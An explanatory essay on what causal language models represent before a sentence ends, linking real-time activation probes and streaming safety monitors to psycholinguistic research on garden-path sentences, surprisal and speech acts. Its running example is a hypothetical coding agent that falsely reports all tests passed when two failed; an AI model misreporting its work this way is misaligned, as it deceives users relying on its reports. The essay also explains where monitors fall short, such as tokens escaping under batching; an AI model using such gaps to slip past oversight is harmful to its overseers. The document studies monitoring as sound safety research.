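# What a language model can represent about an utterance before it ends, and what this means for real-time monitors

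## Prefixes, hidden states and monitors that read them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in small pieces from left to right. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next piece, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. More than one ending is usually possible until the last piece is written, but the companies that run these models want to stop some outputs before they are complete, such as instructions for a weapon or a false report to a user. So they attach a monitor, a second and usually much smaller program that scores the text as the model writes it. Some monitors read the words, while others read the numbers the model computes to produce each word. The second kind can detect only what those numbers contain at that point in the text.

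### How a model gets from a prefix to the next word

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, according to Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026); a German title of 12 words comes to 27 tokens. The prefix is all the text up to a given token, including the user's request and whatever the model has already written. In the book's worked example, the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the prefix and computes the probabilities again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77.

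A neural network called a transformer uses the prefix to compute probabilities for the next token. Each token enters the network as a vector, or list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. The stack usually has 12 layers in small models and 96 or more in large ones (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, an earlier draft of the same book). The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. The program converts the final layer's hidden state at the last position into the next-token probabilities.

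Most of the work inside a layer happens at each position separately. One operation, attention, carries information between positions, and no other part of the network does. It runs as follows. At every position the layer computes three vectors from the current state: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it compares the query at t with the key at each position up to and including t, and gets a similarity score for each. It rescales those scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

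aₜ = αₜ₁v₁ + αₜ₂v₂ + … + αₜₜvₜ

The attention sum for position t includes only positions up to t. During training, the program processes whole texts at once, so the later words are already present. It excludes them by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Jurafsky and Martin explain that predicting the next word would be trivial if the input included it. Models with this restriction are called causal, and Jurafsky and Martin list GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral among them. BERT, an older model that classifies text rather than writing it, uses the words on both sides of each position.

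The hidden state at position t depends only on the prefix, tokens 1 to t. Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends only on token t and its place in the text. The first layer mixes in vectors from positions 1 to t, so its output at t depends only on tokens 1 to t. The second layer mixes in first-layer outputs from the same positions, so its output at t also depends only on those tokens. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

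The keys and values at earlier positions are "independent of subsequent tokens" (*Lexico*, 2024), so the program can keep them in memory, in the KV cache, and never has to recompute them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores a key and a value for every token at every layer. After that, each step processes only the newest token, adds its key and value to the cache, and compares its query with all the stored keys. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), caching reduces the work per new token from an amount that grows with the square of the text's length to one that grows in proportion to the length.

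Jurafsky and Martin have a pair of sentences that brings out the consequence. "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" is about a tired chicken; change the last word to "wide" and "it" is the road. A person who reads up to "it" cannot tell which, and the state at "it" may carry something of both. When "tired" arrives, the model can work out the answer, but it does so in the states at "tired" and after. The state at "it" stays as it was. (Human readers face a related problem in garden path sentences, whose opening suggests one structure and whose later words show that another was meant.)

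### A false report, word by word

For example, a user asks a software agent (a language model that runs programs as well as writing text) to fix some code and check the result. The agent runs the tests, and the log, now part of its prefix, shows that 2 of 40 failed. The agent then writes, "I ran the test suite and all 40 tests passed."

The sentence becomes false only near its end. "I ran" could still turn into "I ran out of time". "I ran the test suite" is a complete claim, and it is true. The agent claims nothing more by adding "and". "All" sounds like the start of a boast, but the sentence could still continue accurately with "all but two of the tests passed".

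| Text so far | An ending that would be true | Is the text so far false? |
|---|---|---|
| I ran the test suite | (a full stop) | No |
| I ran the test suite and all | but two of the tests passed | No |
| I ran the test suite and all 40 tests | ran, but two failed | No |
| I ran the test suite and all 40 tests passed | none | Yes |

"Passed" is the onset, the first point at which the text written so far is itself false. The agent could correct the claim in its next sentence, which would help the user, but the false claim would still be in the text.

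Suppose the same agent runs twice on the same log, and both runs reach "I ran the test suite and all 40 tests". In one run, the next word sampled is "passed". In the other it is "ran", and the sentence goes on to report the two failures. The prefixes are identical up to "tests", so the hidden states are also identical at every layer, apart from rounding differences. Nothing in the state at "tests" distinguishes the run that ends in a falsehood from the one that doesn't.

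That state may still represent that two tests failed, because the log is in the prefix. The model also uses the state to compute the probabilities of "passed" and "ran", but the state cannot represent which word is drawn, because the draw has not happened yet. Experiments are needed to determine whether it represents anything one could call an intention to mislead.

### Probes, guard models and streaming monitors

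A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built to detect harmful exchanges. In its simplest form it is a single line of arithmetic:

score at position t = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in hₜ, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a developer collects texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the language model, records the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels, leaving the language model unchanged.

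Probes add little computation because they read hidden states that the model has to compute anyway. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They matched medium-sized language models acting as monitors while using about a millionth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of more than 10,000-fold, and its results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. That paper's experiments score only users' prompts, which are complete when the probe reads them, so the results are weak evidence about how well probes work on half-written answers.

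A streaming monitor has the harder task because it scores text while the model is generating it, and can stop the text before it is complete. Cunningham and colleagues needed a score at every position because Anthropic shows users the response as it is generated. The model draws a token and processes it, which produces the state at that position. The probe then scores that state before the model draws the next token. To prevent "passed", a probe must therefore fire on an earlier state, such as the one at "tests", because the state at "passed" exists only after the model has written that word.

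In practice, generation may stop even later. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that runs probes during generation. When the model serves one request at a time, the library can stop generation before the next token. Commercial services mostly use engines that process many users' requests together in a batch. Khatri warns that on vLLM, a widely used engine of this kind, at least one more token will get out, and a few under heavy load. The library can also run a probe alongside generation without adding delay, but the probe then cannot stop the output.

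The older alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the text, such as Meta's Llama Guard. It needs no access to the internals of the model it checks, so a developer can use it with any commercial service, whereas a probe works only on the model whose hidden states it was trained on. Both can predict from a prefix whether a response will be harmful, though neither has access to the words that haven't been written yet. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a separate model to make this prediction token by token as a response is written. Khatri's claim that a probe can flag a response before the problematic words appear and a text classifier cannot is therefore too strong.

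The probe's advantage, if it has one, is that its input comes from the computation that produces the next word. A guard model given the text up to "all 40 tests" must predict how a different model tends to continue. There is some evidence that using both kinds of input helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with an external classifier resisted attacks better than either did alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Anthropic also says in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its plain-language account of the same system, that attackers find internal states much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. It gives no figures for this claim, which is probably best treated as a hypothesis for now.

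### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A probe returns a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the monitor acts. Suppose a developer tests a probe on eight reports from the agent. The three false reports score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five honest ones score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

One way to grade the probe without choosing a threshold is to pair each false report with each honest one, which makes 15 pairs, and count how often the false report scores higher. The false report with a score of 0.9 scores higher than all five honest reports, the one with 0.7 scores higher than four, and the one with 0.4 scores higher than three. The total is 12 out of 15, or 0.8. This figure is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

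A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and it should be judged by how many false reports it catches and how many honest ones it flags at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

| Threshold | False reports caught | Honest reports flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

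The AUROC is 0.8 in every row. A monitor with a high AUROC can therefore perform disappointingly at the strict thresholds that a public service needs. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of the cases it was meant to catch, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They conclude that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

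Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when false reports are rare. If 10 reports in 10,000 are false, a monitor with those figures catches about 4 of them and flags about 100 honest ones. Anthropic reports that its current design refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to one of its models. At that rate, a monitor would flag about 5 honest reports in the same 10,000.

### Too late or too early

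A monitor that waits for the whole response bases its decision on the most evidence. But as Li and colleagues describe, the service must then either show users text that the monitor may later withdraw, or make them wait until the check is over. Showing the text early can do more harm when it comes from an agent, because another program may act on "all 40 tests passed" and release the code before the monitor withdraws the claim.

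Stopping early also has drawbacks. *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's instructions for developers, explains that when a streaming classifier interrupts a response, the response breaks off with a code that marks it as a refusal. The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. If a monitor cuts off an honest report at "all 40 tests", the user doesn't learn that two tests failed and may lose the rest of the session.

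Even a perfect probe would make some of these errors. Suppose that from this prefix the agent continues to the false ending in 70 runs out of 100 and to a truthful one in the other 30. The outcome probability, the chance that the finished text will have the property, is then 70%, and a probe that reads only the prefix can at best estimate that probability. All 100 runs share the same hidden state at "tests", so the probe gives them the same score, and a monitor with a fixed threshold stops either all of them or none. Stopping them prevents 70 false reports but also cuts off 30 honest ones. If the monitor waits one more word, it can separate the two groups perfectly, but by then 70 of the reports already contain the word "passed".

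## What human listeners work out before a sentence ends

People listening to speech, like causal language models, receive words one at a time and cannot use the ones still to come. Psychologists have spent about fifty years measuring what listeners work out before an utterance ends. Their experiments show which properties of an utterance listeners can work out early, and from what information, though they don't show what a model's hidden states contain.

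### Listeners do not wait for the end

In a shadowing task, a person repeats recorded speech aloud while still listening to it. The psychologist William Marslen-Wilson found that some people can do this with a delay of about 250 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. In *Sentence perception as an interactive parallel process* (1975), he changed one syllable in some of the recorded words to turn them into non-words. Shadowers often said the original word instead, and did so more often when it fitted the grammar and meaning of the sentence. This suggests that they were already using grammar and meaning as they repeated the words, rather than copying the sounds first and working out the meaning later.

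In *Perceiving Speech and Perceiving Words*, Marslen-Wilson estimates from later experiments that listeners recognize a word in context about 200 ms after it starts. The words lasted 375 to 420 ms, so listeners had heard only about half of each word when they recognized it.

Listeners also use a word to narrow down what comes after it. Altmann and Kamide (1999), in *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, showed 24 students pictures such as one of a boy sitting among a cake, a train set, a toy car and a balloon. The students heard either "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake" while a camera tracked their eyes. The boy could move any of the objects, but he could eat only the cake. In the first experiment, the students judged whether each sentence could apply to its picture. In the second, 24 other students looked and listened without making a judgment.

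| | After "eat" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| With a judgment to make: looked at the cake before the word "cake" began | 54% of trials | 38% of trials |
| Average first look at the cake | 85 ms before the word | 127 ms after it began |
| No judgment to make: looked at the cake before the word "cake" began | 32% of trials | 18% of trials |
| Average first look at the cake | 291 ms after the word began | 536 ms after it began |

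An eye movement can take up to 200 ms to prepare, so many of the early looks after "eat" must have started from the verb. The effect is smaller than many retellings suggest. Altmann and Kamide write in their abstract that looks began before the word "cake" in both experiments, but on average they did so only in the first. Some early looks had nothing to do with the verb. When 50 other people saw the pictures and completed fragments like "the boy will move the", they chose the target object about twice as often as any other single object. The verb's own contribution is the difference between the two columns, which is 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 14 in the second.

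The same narrowing happens without a picture. Altmann and Kamide describe an earlier reading study by Altmann in which Andrea writes a card for either an infant or a politician, and the next sentence begins "She sent a little rattle". Readers judged, word by word, whether the text still made sense. They rejected "rattle" on 30% of trials when the card was for a politician and on 5% when it was for an infant. The text had not yet said who would receive the rattle, so readers must have already assumed it was the person who got the card.

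### When the first structure is the wrong one

Interpreting each word as it arrives sometimes leads to mistakes, because later words can rule out a structure that fit the earlier ones. The psychologist Thomas Bever published the most famous example in 1970: "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most people take "raced" as the main verb and then can't find a place for "fell". The horse that fell is the one that somebody raced past the barn. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an easier example of these garden path sentences: "As we embraced the diva belted out La vie en rose." Readers first think that we embraced the diva, then discover at "belted" that we embraced each other. Replacing "the diva" with "they" removes the problem, because "they" can't be the object of "embraced".

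Researchers disagree about what a reader has in mind before the decisive word. In 1979 the linguist Lyn Frazier proposed a serial account, in which readers build one structure at a time and choose it quickly by simple rules. One rule is to prefer the structure with the fewest parts. Another is to attach a new phrase to the clause already under way, which makes "the diva" the object of "embraced". If the choice is wrong, the reader has to go back and build another structure, which takes time. Frazier also held that grammar alone guides the first choice, and that readers use meaning and context later.

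Another eye-tracking study, by Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues in 1995, found evidence against that last claim. People heard instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box". If they could see only one apple, they tended to look at an empty towel, as if the apple should go there. If they could see two apples, one of them on a towel, they mostly understood at once that "on the towel" identified the apple to pick up. What people could see therefore affected how they interpreted the sentence's structure before it ended.

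In parallel accounts, readers keep several structures at once and rank them. Edward Gibson proposed in his 1991 dissertation that they drop a structure when it needs much more memory than the best one. In Daniel Jurafsky's 1996 model, they drop a structure when it becomes much less probable than the favorite. Both models can explain why readers struggle with the horse sentence, because readers would have dropped the structure they need before they reach "fell".

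If Frazier is right, an ideal brain-reading device could find only the mistaken structure at the word "barn". If readers consider several structures in parallel, it might also find the correct one, ranked lower. Researchers have since looked for both structures inside language models.

### Surprisal

The linguist John Hale took parallelism to its limit. In Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, the reader keeps every structure that fits the words so far, and a word is hard to process if it rules out structures that together had a high probability. The measure of this difficulty is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

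surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with a probability of one half has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, so their surprisals are about 1.2 and 3.6 bits.

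Hale calculated the surprisal of words in Bever's sentence using a very small grammar, whose main probabilities he estimated from 500 sentences of newspaper text. In that sample, noun phrases with the structure of "the horse raced past the barn" were about seven times rarer than simple ones like "the horse". The grammar has only two nouns, so "horse" has a surprisal of 1 bit. "Raced" and "past" have less than 0.2 bits each, but "fell" has 5.9 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 60.

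Hale found a weaker effect in a second pair of sentences, "the banker told about the buy-back resigned" and "the banker who was told about the buy-back resigned". The words "who was" prevent the wrong reading. Surprisal at "resigned" was 6.7 bits in the first sentence and 5.9 in the second, so removing the ambiguity lowered surprisal, as expected, but most of it remained.

In *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, the linguist Roger Levy (2007) gives a reason why surprisal should measure effort. He treats understanding as a set of probabilities over all the complete sentences, with their structures, that the words so far could turn into. Each new word changes those probabilities. Levy measures the size of the change by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and proves that it equals the word's surprisal.

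A simplified version of the diva sentence shows why. Suppose that after "As we embraced the diva", a reader assigns 95% probability to sentences in which we embraced her and 5% to sentences in which she is about to do something. Suppose "belted" is impossible as the next word in the first group and certain in the second. "Belted" then has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. When the word arrives, the second group goes from 5% to 100%, so each sentence in it becomes 20 times as likely. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of that factor over the remaining sentences, so it is also log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. If a comma after "embraced" had already raised the second group to 95%, the surprisal of "belted" would be only 0.07 bits.

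Some of the better evidence for surprisal comes from languages that put the verb at the end of the clause. Surprisal predicts that a final verb gets easier to read as more phrases come before it, because each phrase gives another clue to what the verb will be and when it will come. If difficulty came mainly from memory load, the verb should get harder, because the reader has to connect all of those phrases to it. Levy shows that reading times in German follow the surprisal pattern closely. He also reports experiments on English relative clauses whose results seem to depend on memory load as well, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists the cause of garden path difficulty as unresolved.

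Levy points out that surprisal predicts the same difficulty for any two systems that give every word the same probability, even if they use quite different structures to compute those probabilities. A slow reading time at "fell" is therefore evidence that the word was unexpected, but it doesn't show which structures the reader was holding one word earlier.

### The first reading can survive the correction

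Readers can keep a conclusion from a mistaken reading even after the sentence has ended and they have accepted the correct structure. Kiel Christianson and colleagues tested this in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (2001). People read sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" and then answered questions. They generally understood that the baby had spit up, but many also said that Anna had dressed the baby, although in the sentence she is dressing herself.

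Similarly, Ferreira (2004) reports that when a speaker says the wrong verb and then replaces it, information from the wrong verb lingers in the listener's interpretation. If the software agent corrects "all 40 tests passed" in its next sentence, some readers may therefore still believe part of the false claim, so it's better to stop the claim before they see it.

### From structure to what the speaker is doing

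Besides a sentence's grammar, a monitor usually has to identify what the speaker is doing by saying it, such as asking, offering or refusing. Philosophers and linguists call this a speech act. The words alone often don't determine the speech act. "I have a credit card" can answer a question, turn down a loan or lead up to an offer of help, depending on what the other person has just said.

Gisladottir, Chwilla and Levinson (2015), in *Conversation Electrified*, used this to separate the speech act from the words. They wrote 126 Dutch replies and put each after three different first turns, making 378 short dialogues. Actors recorded the replies from a list, without the first turns, and the same neutral recording was used in all three dialogues. The replies had three to seven words and lasted 1,175 ms on average. Each participant heard each reply only once, then clicked to indicate whether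 the second speaker was answering, declining or offering.

The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the dialogues. Single recordings are noisy, so they averaged many, aligned to the start of the first or last word of the reply. They kept data from 42 of the 44 participants and used the answers as the baseline.

| First turn | What "I have a credit card" does | Participants who identified it | Brain response compared with an answer |
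|---|---|---|---|
| How are you going to pay for the ticket? | Answers | 98.5% | (standard of comparison) |
| I can lend you money for the ticket. | Declines | 96.5% | Differs from 400 ms after the reply begins; no difference at the last word |
| I don't have any money to pay for the ticket. | Leads up to an offer | 94.8% | Differs from 200 ms; differs again late in the response to the last word |

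The last word of a reply began after about 490 ms on average, so both early differences appeared before listeners heard it. At 200 ms they had heard little more than the first word, which was usually "ik" ("I") and lasted 141 ms on average.

The experiment doesn't establish that people recognize an offer within a fifth of a second. The replies sounded the same, so sound can't explain the difference, but the first turns differed, and listeners may still have been thinking about "I don't have any money" when the reply began. Gisladottir and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't pinpoint when recognition occurs. They also leave to future studies why the effect for offers of help came before the effect for refusals, even though offers were less predictable in these dialogues.

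The responses to the last word are more informative. Gisladottir and colleagues predicted that listeners would already know the speech act by then, so the responses would no longer differ. They found this for refusals. Their explanation is that someone who has just made an offer expects the other person to accept or decline. Starting the reply with "I" rather than "Oh great" makes an acceptance less likely, and continuing with "have" makes it less likely still. The words "credit card" then add only the reason for refusing. Finding no measurable difference is weaker evidence than finding one would be, but it is consistent with this explanation.

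The prediction failed for the lead-up to an offer. The response to the last word differed from that in refusals between 600 and 1,000 ms after the word began, and from that in answers between 900 and 1,000 ms. When somebody says they have no money, the other person might sympathize, complain of the same problem, suggest something or offer help. The first turn narrows the possibilities much less than it does before an answer or a refusal, and listeners seem to need the whole reply.

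Participants knew the three possible labels in advance, so they may have been guessing from the first turn in a way that people in a real conversation don't. Gisladottir and colleagues say that the main effects appeared again in a follow-up that asked only true-or-false questions about the dialogues. The recordings also had flat intonation, and ordinary intonation might have revealed the offers sooner.

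### Expecting a speech act before the first word

Gisladottir, Bögels and Levinson (2018), in *Oscillatory Brain Responses Reflect Anticipation during Comprehension of Speech Acts*, looked for signs of anticipation in the silence before the reply. Using the same dialogues, they measured alpha (8 to 12 cycles per second) and beta (13 to 30) brain rhythms, which usually weaken when people expect something. These rhythms were weaker just before refusals than before answers or lead-ups to an offer. The researchers had expected a drop before answers too, because a question narrows down the reply about as much as an offer does, so the result only partly supports their hypothesis.

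The researchers had added filler dialogues in which the other person accepts the offer, so that after an offer an acceptance was as likely as a refusal. Listeners could not tell from the silence which was coming. The weaker activity "before refusals" must therefore be a response to having heard an offer, and it should also appear before acceptances. Like the hidden state at "all 40 tests", the signal can reflect what is likely to follow, but not which possibility will occur.

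The timing of conversation also supports early recognition, without relying on brain recordings. The most common gap between turns is about 200 ms. Preparing even a one-word reply takes at least 600 ms, according to the production experiments that Gisladottir and colleagues cite, and longer replies take longer. Someone who replies after a 200 ms gap must therefore have started preparing at least 400 ms before the other speaker finished, and to prepare a suitable reply, they need to know what that speaker is doing.

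The argument shows that recognition comes before the end of the utterance, but not necessarily before the last word. In the 2015 recordings, a listener with a one-word reply would have to start preparing it 775 ms into an average utterance. The last word has begun 285 ms earlier, and Marslen-Wilson estimates that recognizing a word in context takes 200 ms. On these averages, the listener has just enough time to recognize the last word before starting to prepare the reply. Longer replies would leave less time, so they would be stronger evidence that recognition comes before the last word.

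### What listeners cannot get from the words

In 2005 Katherine DeLong and colleagues reported that people expect exact words as well as kinds of things. Their participants read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", followed by either "a kite" or "an airplane". The less people expected "an", the larger their brain response to it. Since "a" and "an" mean the same thing, the effect suggested that readers already had the word "kite" in mind, including its first sound.

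In *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (2018), Mante Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 participants. They found the well-known larger response to an unexpected noun, but no convincing effect at the article before it. Listeners who hear that the boy "will eat" may therefore think of something edible without preparing the word "cake". Unlike people, a language model has to give every possible next token a probability.

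Lies are much harder for people to recognize than speech acts, even when they have heard everything. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). The judges, who had no special training or equipment, had to say whether a person was lying or telling the truth. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, which means their false positive rate for lies was 39%.

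The credit card example makes the reason fairly clear. Someone who says "I have a credit card" is turning down the loan whether or not they have a card, so a listener can recognize the refusal without knowing if the statement is true. To recognize a lie, the listener needs to know both that the speaker has no card and that the speaker knows this. Most judges in deception experiments have no such information, so they have to rely on the speaker's manner and on how plausible the story sounds, and neither is a good guide.

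The same should hold for any reader, human or machine, that works from left to right. It can often identify a sentence's structure and speech act early if the context narrows the possibilities. If the user has asked whether the tests passed, "I ran the test suite and" is clearly the start of a report. Whether the report is deceptive depends on facts outside the sentence, and an early warning is possible only if the reader has access to them. If the log shows that tests failed, a reader who has seen it can recognize the false claim at the word "passed", but one who hasn't could finish the sentence with no reason to doubt it.

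## What a language model holds at an ambiguous word

When a language model has read as far as "As we embraced the diva", researchers can record its hidden state, decode it, change it and see how the predictions change. Psychologists can't look inside a human reader at that point and count the structures there. Researchers have used these methods on garden path sentences to ask whether the model's state represents one reading or several, and what happens when a later word rules one out.

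That state still depends only on the words so far. *ICA Lens* (2026), a study of the components of hidden states, uses a passage that mentions a bank with vaults and then a bank of earth beside a river. At the second "bank", the state can represent the financial sense and an expected contrast, but it can't yet represent anything about earth.

### From surprisal to hidden states

Early evidence came from *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019), which measured surprisal in four networks of older designs than the transformer. The test used 32 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle." All four networks gave "took off" a higher surprisal than they did when a comma followed "scratched", so before "took" each must have favored the reading in which the dog scratched the vet. In the two networks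 trained on 90 million tokens or more, the effect was smaller when the verb was "struggled", which can't take an object. The two trained on about a million tokens showed no reliable difference between the verbs.

Levy pointed out that surprisal can't show which structures lie behind a prediction. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, therefore trained probes on the hidden states of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One probe measures the distance between the states of two words and links words that are close. After "Even though the band left the party", it links "party" to "left", as if the band had left a party. If the next word is "went", its state is closer to the state at "party" than the state at "left" is, and the probe now links "party" to "went". The states at "left" and "party" stay the same, but adding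 the state at "went" changes the structure that the probe recovers from the whole set.

To test whether GPT-2 uses this information, Eisape and colleagues shifted its hidden states slightly to make one reading more probable according to a probe, then measured the model's predictions. At the most responsive layer, shifting the states toward the reading in which the band simply left made matching continuations about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives the change as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20; a factor of 8 is 3 bits.) Shifts based on only one of the three probe designs had the expected effect, although the other two designs also recovered structure from the states. A probe can therefore recover a property accurately from numbers that the model doesn't rely on.

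### Features for two readings at once

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the parts of a model that make it favor one reading. They studied two open models: Pythia-70m, which is very small, with about 70 million parameters (the learned numbers in a network), and Google's Gemma-2-2b, which has more than 2 billion. They cut off garden path sentences after the ambiguous noun and compared the probabilities of two next tokens, one for each reading.

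| | "Signed" sentences (linguists' label: NP/Z) | "Knew" sentences (NP/S) |
|---|---|---|
| Text so far | After the politician signed the bill | The guitarist knew the song |
| Next token if the noun is the verb's object | a comma | a full stop |
| Next token if the noun starts a new clause | was | was |
| Reading that both models favored | object | new clause |

There were 24 sentences of each type. Early on, Hanna and Mueller dropped a third type, like Bever's horse sentence, because neither test token got much probability. When they removed the ambiguity by changing the verb, the probabilities also moved as expected. For instance, "rejected", which needs an object, raised the probability of the comma.

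The next step was to break the models' internal vectors into parts that a person can interpret. A single number in such a vector often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

vector ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + a constant

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the amount of that pattern present, which is zero for most patterns on most text. Training adjusts the patterns so that a few of them can closely reconstruct the vector. There were 32,768 patterns for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

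Hanna and Mueller estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the difference between the two test probabilities, and kept the features with a large effect. For Pythia, this left 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences, which they labeled by hand. Most features in the early layers each detect a single word. One detects "the", which has no bearing on either reading, but the feature still affected the result. Features in the later layers respond more to grammar. One is active wherever a subordinate clause could end, another on object nouns, and another on the subjects of embedded clauses.

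Hanna and Mueller then changed these features while the model was running. At "bill", they switched the subject features on and the object features off, and they moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia then gave "was" more probability than the comma. The opposite changes reversed its preference in the "knew" sentences, while changing the same number of random features did nothing. The same interventions worked on about 15,900 sentences from a larger collection. In Gemma, the changes to the "knew" sentences raised the full stop above "was", but only to a probability of 0.004, so nearly all the probability had gone to other words.

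Without any intervention, features for both readings were active in Pythia. For both sentence types, their mean activation was between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half of the features in each group were active. At least some sentences must have activated both groups, because the two shares could not both be above one half if the model had committed to a single reading in every sentence. Probes of Eisape and colleagues' design also gave both readings a moderate probability in Pythia, but this is weaker support because the probes gave some probability to the excluded reading even in most of the unambiguous sentences.

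The lists of features are far from complete. Hanna and Mueller left the earliest layers intact and measured how much of the full model's preference the listed features reproduce, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Model | "Signed" sentences | "Knew" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The score of 3.48 means that the listed features prefer one reading more than three times as strongly as the full model does, probably because the list is missing many features for the object reading. Getting a score near 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The interventions are still good evidence that features for each reading exist and affect the next word, but they don't show how much weight the full model gives each reading. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

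Keeping both readings makes for better predictions. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, explain that the most accurate estimate of the next word is an average over all the readings, weighted by how probable each one is:

P(next word | prefix) = Σ P(next word | reading, prefix) × P(reading | prefix)

Suppose that in "After the politician signed the bill", there is a 0.9 probability that "the bill" is the object of "signed" and a 0.1 probability that it starts a new clause. If "was" is impossible as the next word under the first reading and has a probability of 0.25 under the second, its overall probability is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. A model that dropped the less likely reading would give "was" a probability of zero.

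### When a later word rules one reading out

A person who finds that "was" doesn't fit can reread the earlier words. A causal model doesn't recompute its state at "bill", so any correction has to appear in its states at "was" or later.

Hanna and Mueller distinguish two possible forms of the correction. In repair, later positions use the grammatical features computed earlier and select among them. In reanalysis, later positions build new features from neutral information, such as which words occurred, without using the earlier ones. To test which happens, they gave the models complete sentences followed by questions. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Each sentence had one question whose answer was yes and one whose answer was no, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, as Pythia did. Gemma answered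 83.3% correctly for the "knew" sentences and 70.9% for the "signed" sentences, with 48 questions of each type.

The features behind Gemma's answers barely overlapped with those behind its next-word predictions. Of all the features on either list, 0% were on both for the "knew" sentences and 0.2% for the "signed" sentences. Changing the earlier features also had little effect on the answers. These results count against repair, but Hanna and Mueller also found no sign of new grammatical features. The features that mattered most for the answers were unrelated to grammar, and many promoted "Yes" and were otherwise active on phrases like "Of course".

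I would not conclude from this that Gemma never works out the correct structure.

It scored well above chance, so something useful reached the later positions, and the overlap compares two lists, at least one of which is very incomplete. The method may also miss things because standard sparse autoencoders treat each position independently. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in a hidden state. The paper proposes an alternative that separates what the context predicts from what is new at each position, and reports that it parses garden path sentences correctly, while standard autoencoders struggle.

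Studies of other models give less detail about the mechanism. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and many language models comprehension questions. Both had trouble with particular structures, and some models' results correlated closely with people's. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On average, the model wrote more after sentences like "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion" than after versions with the clauses in a clearer order. The difference was small, but it is consistent with the extra work happening at later positions.

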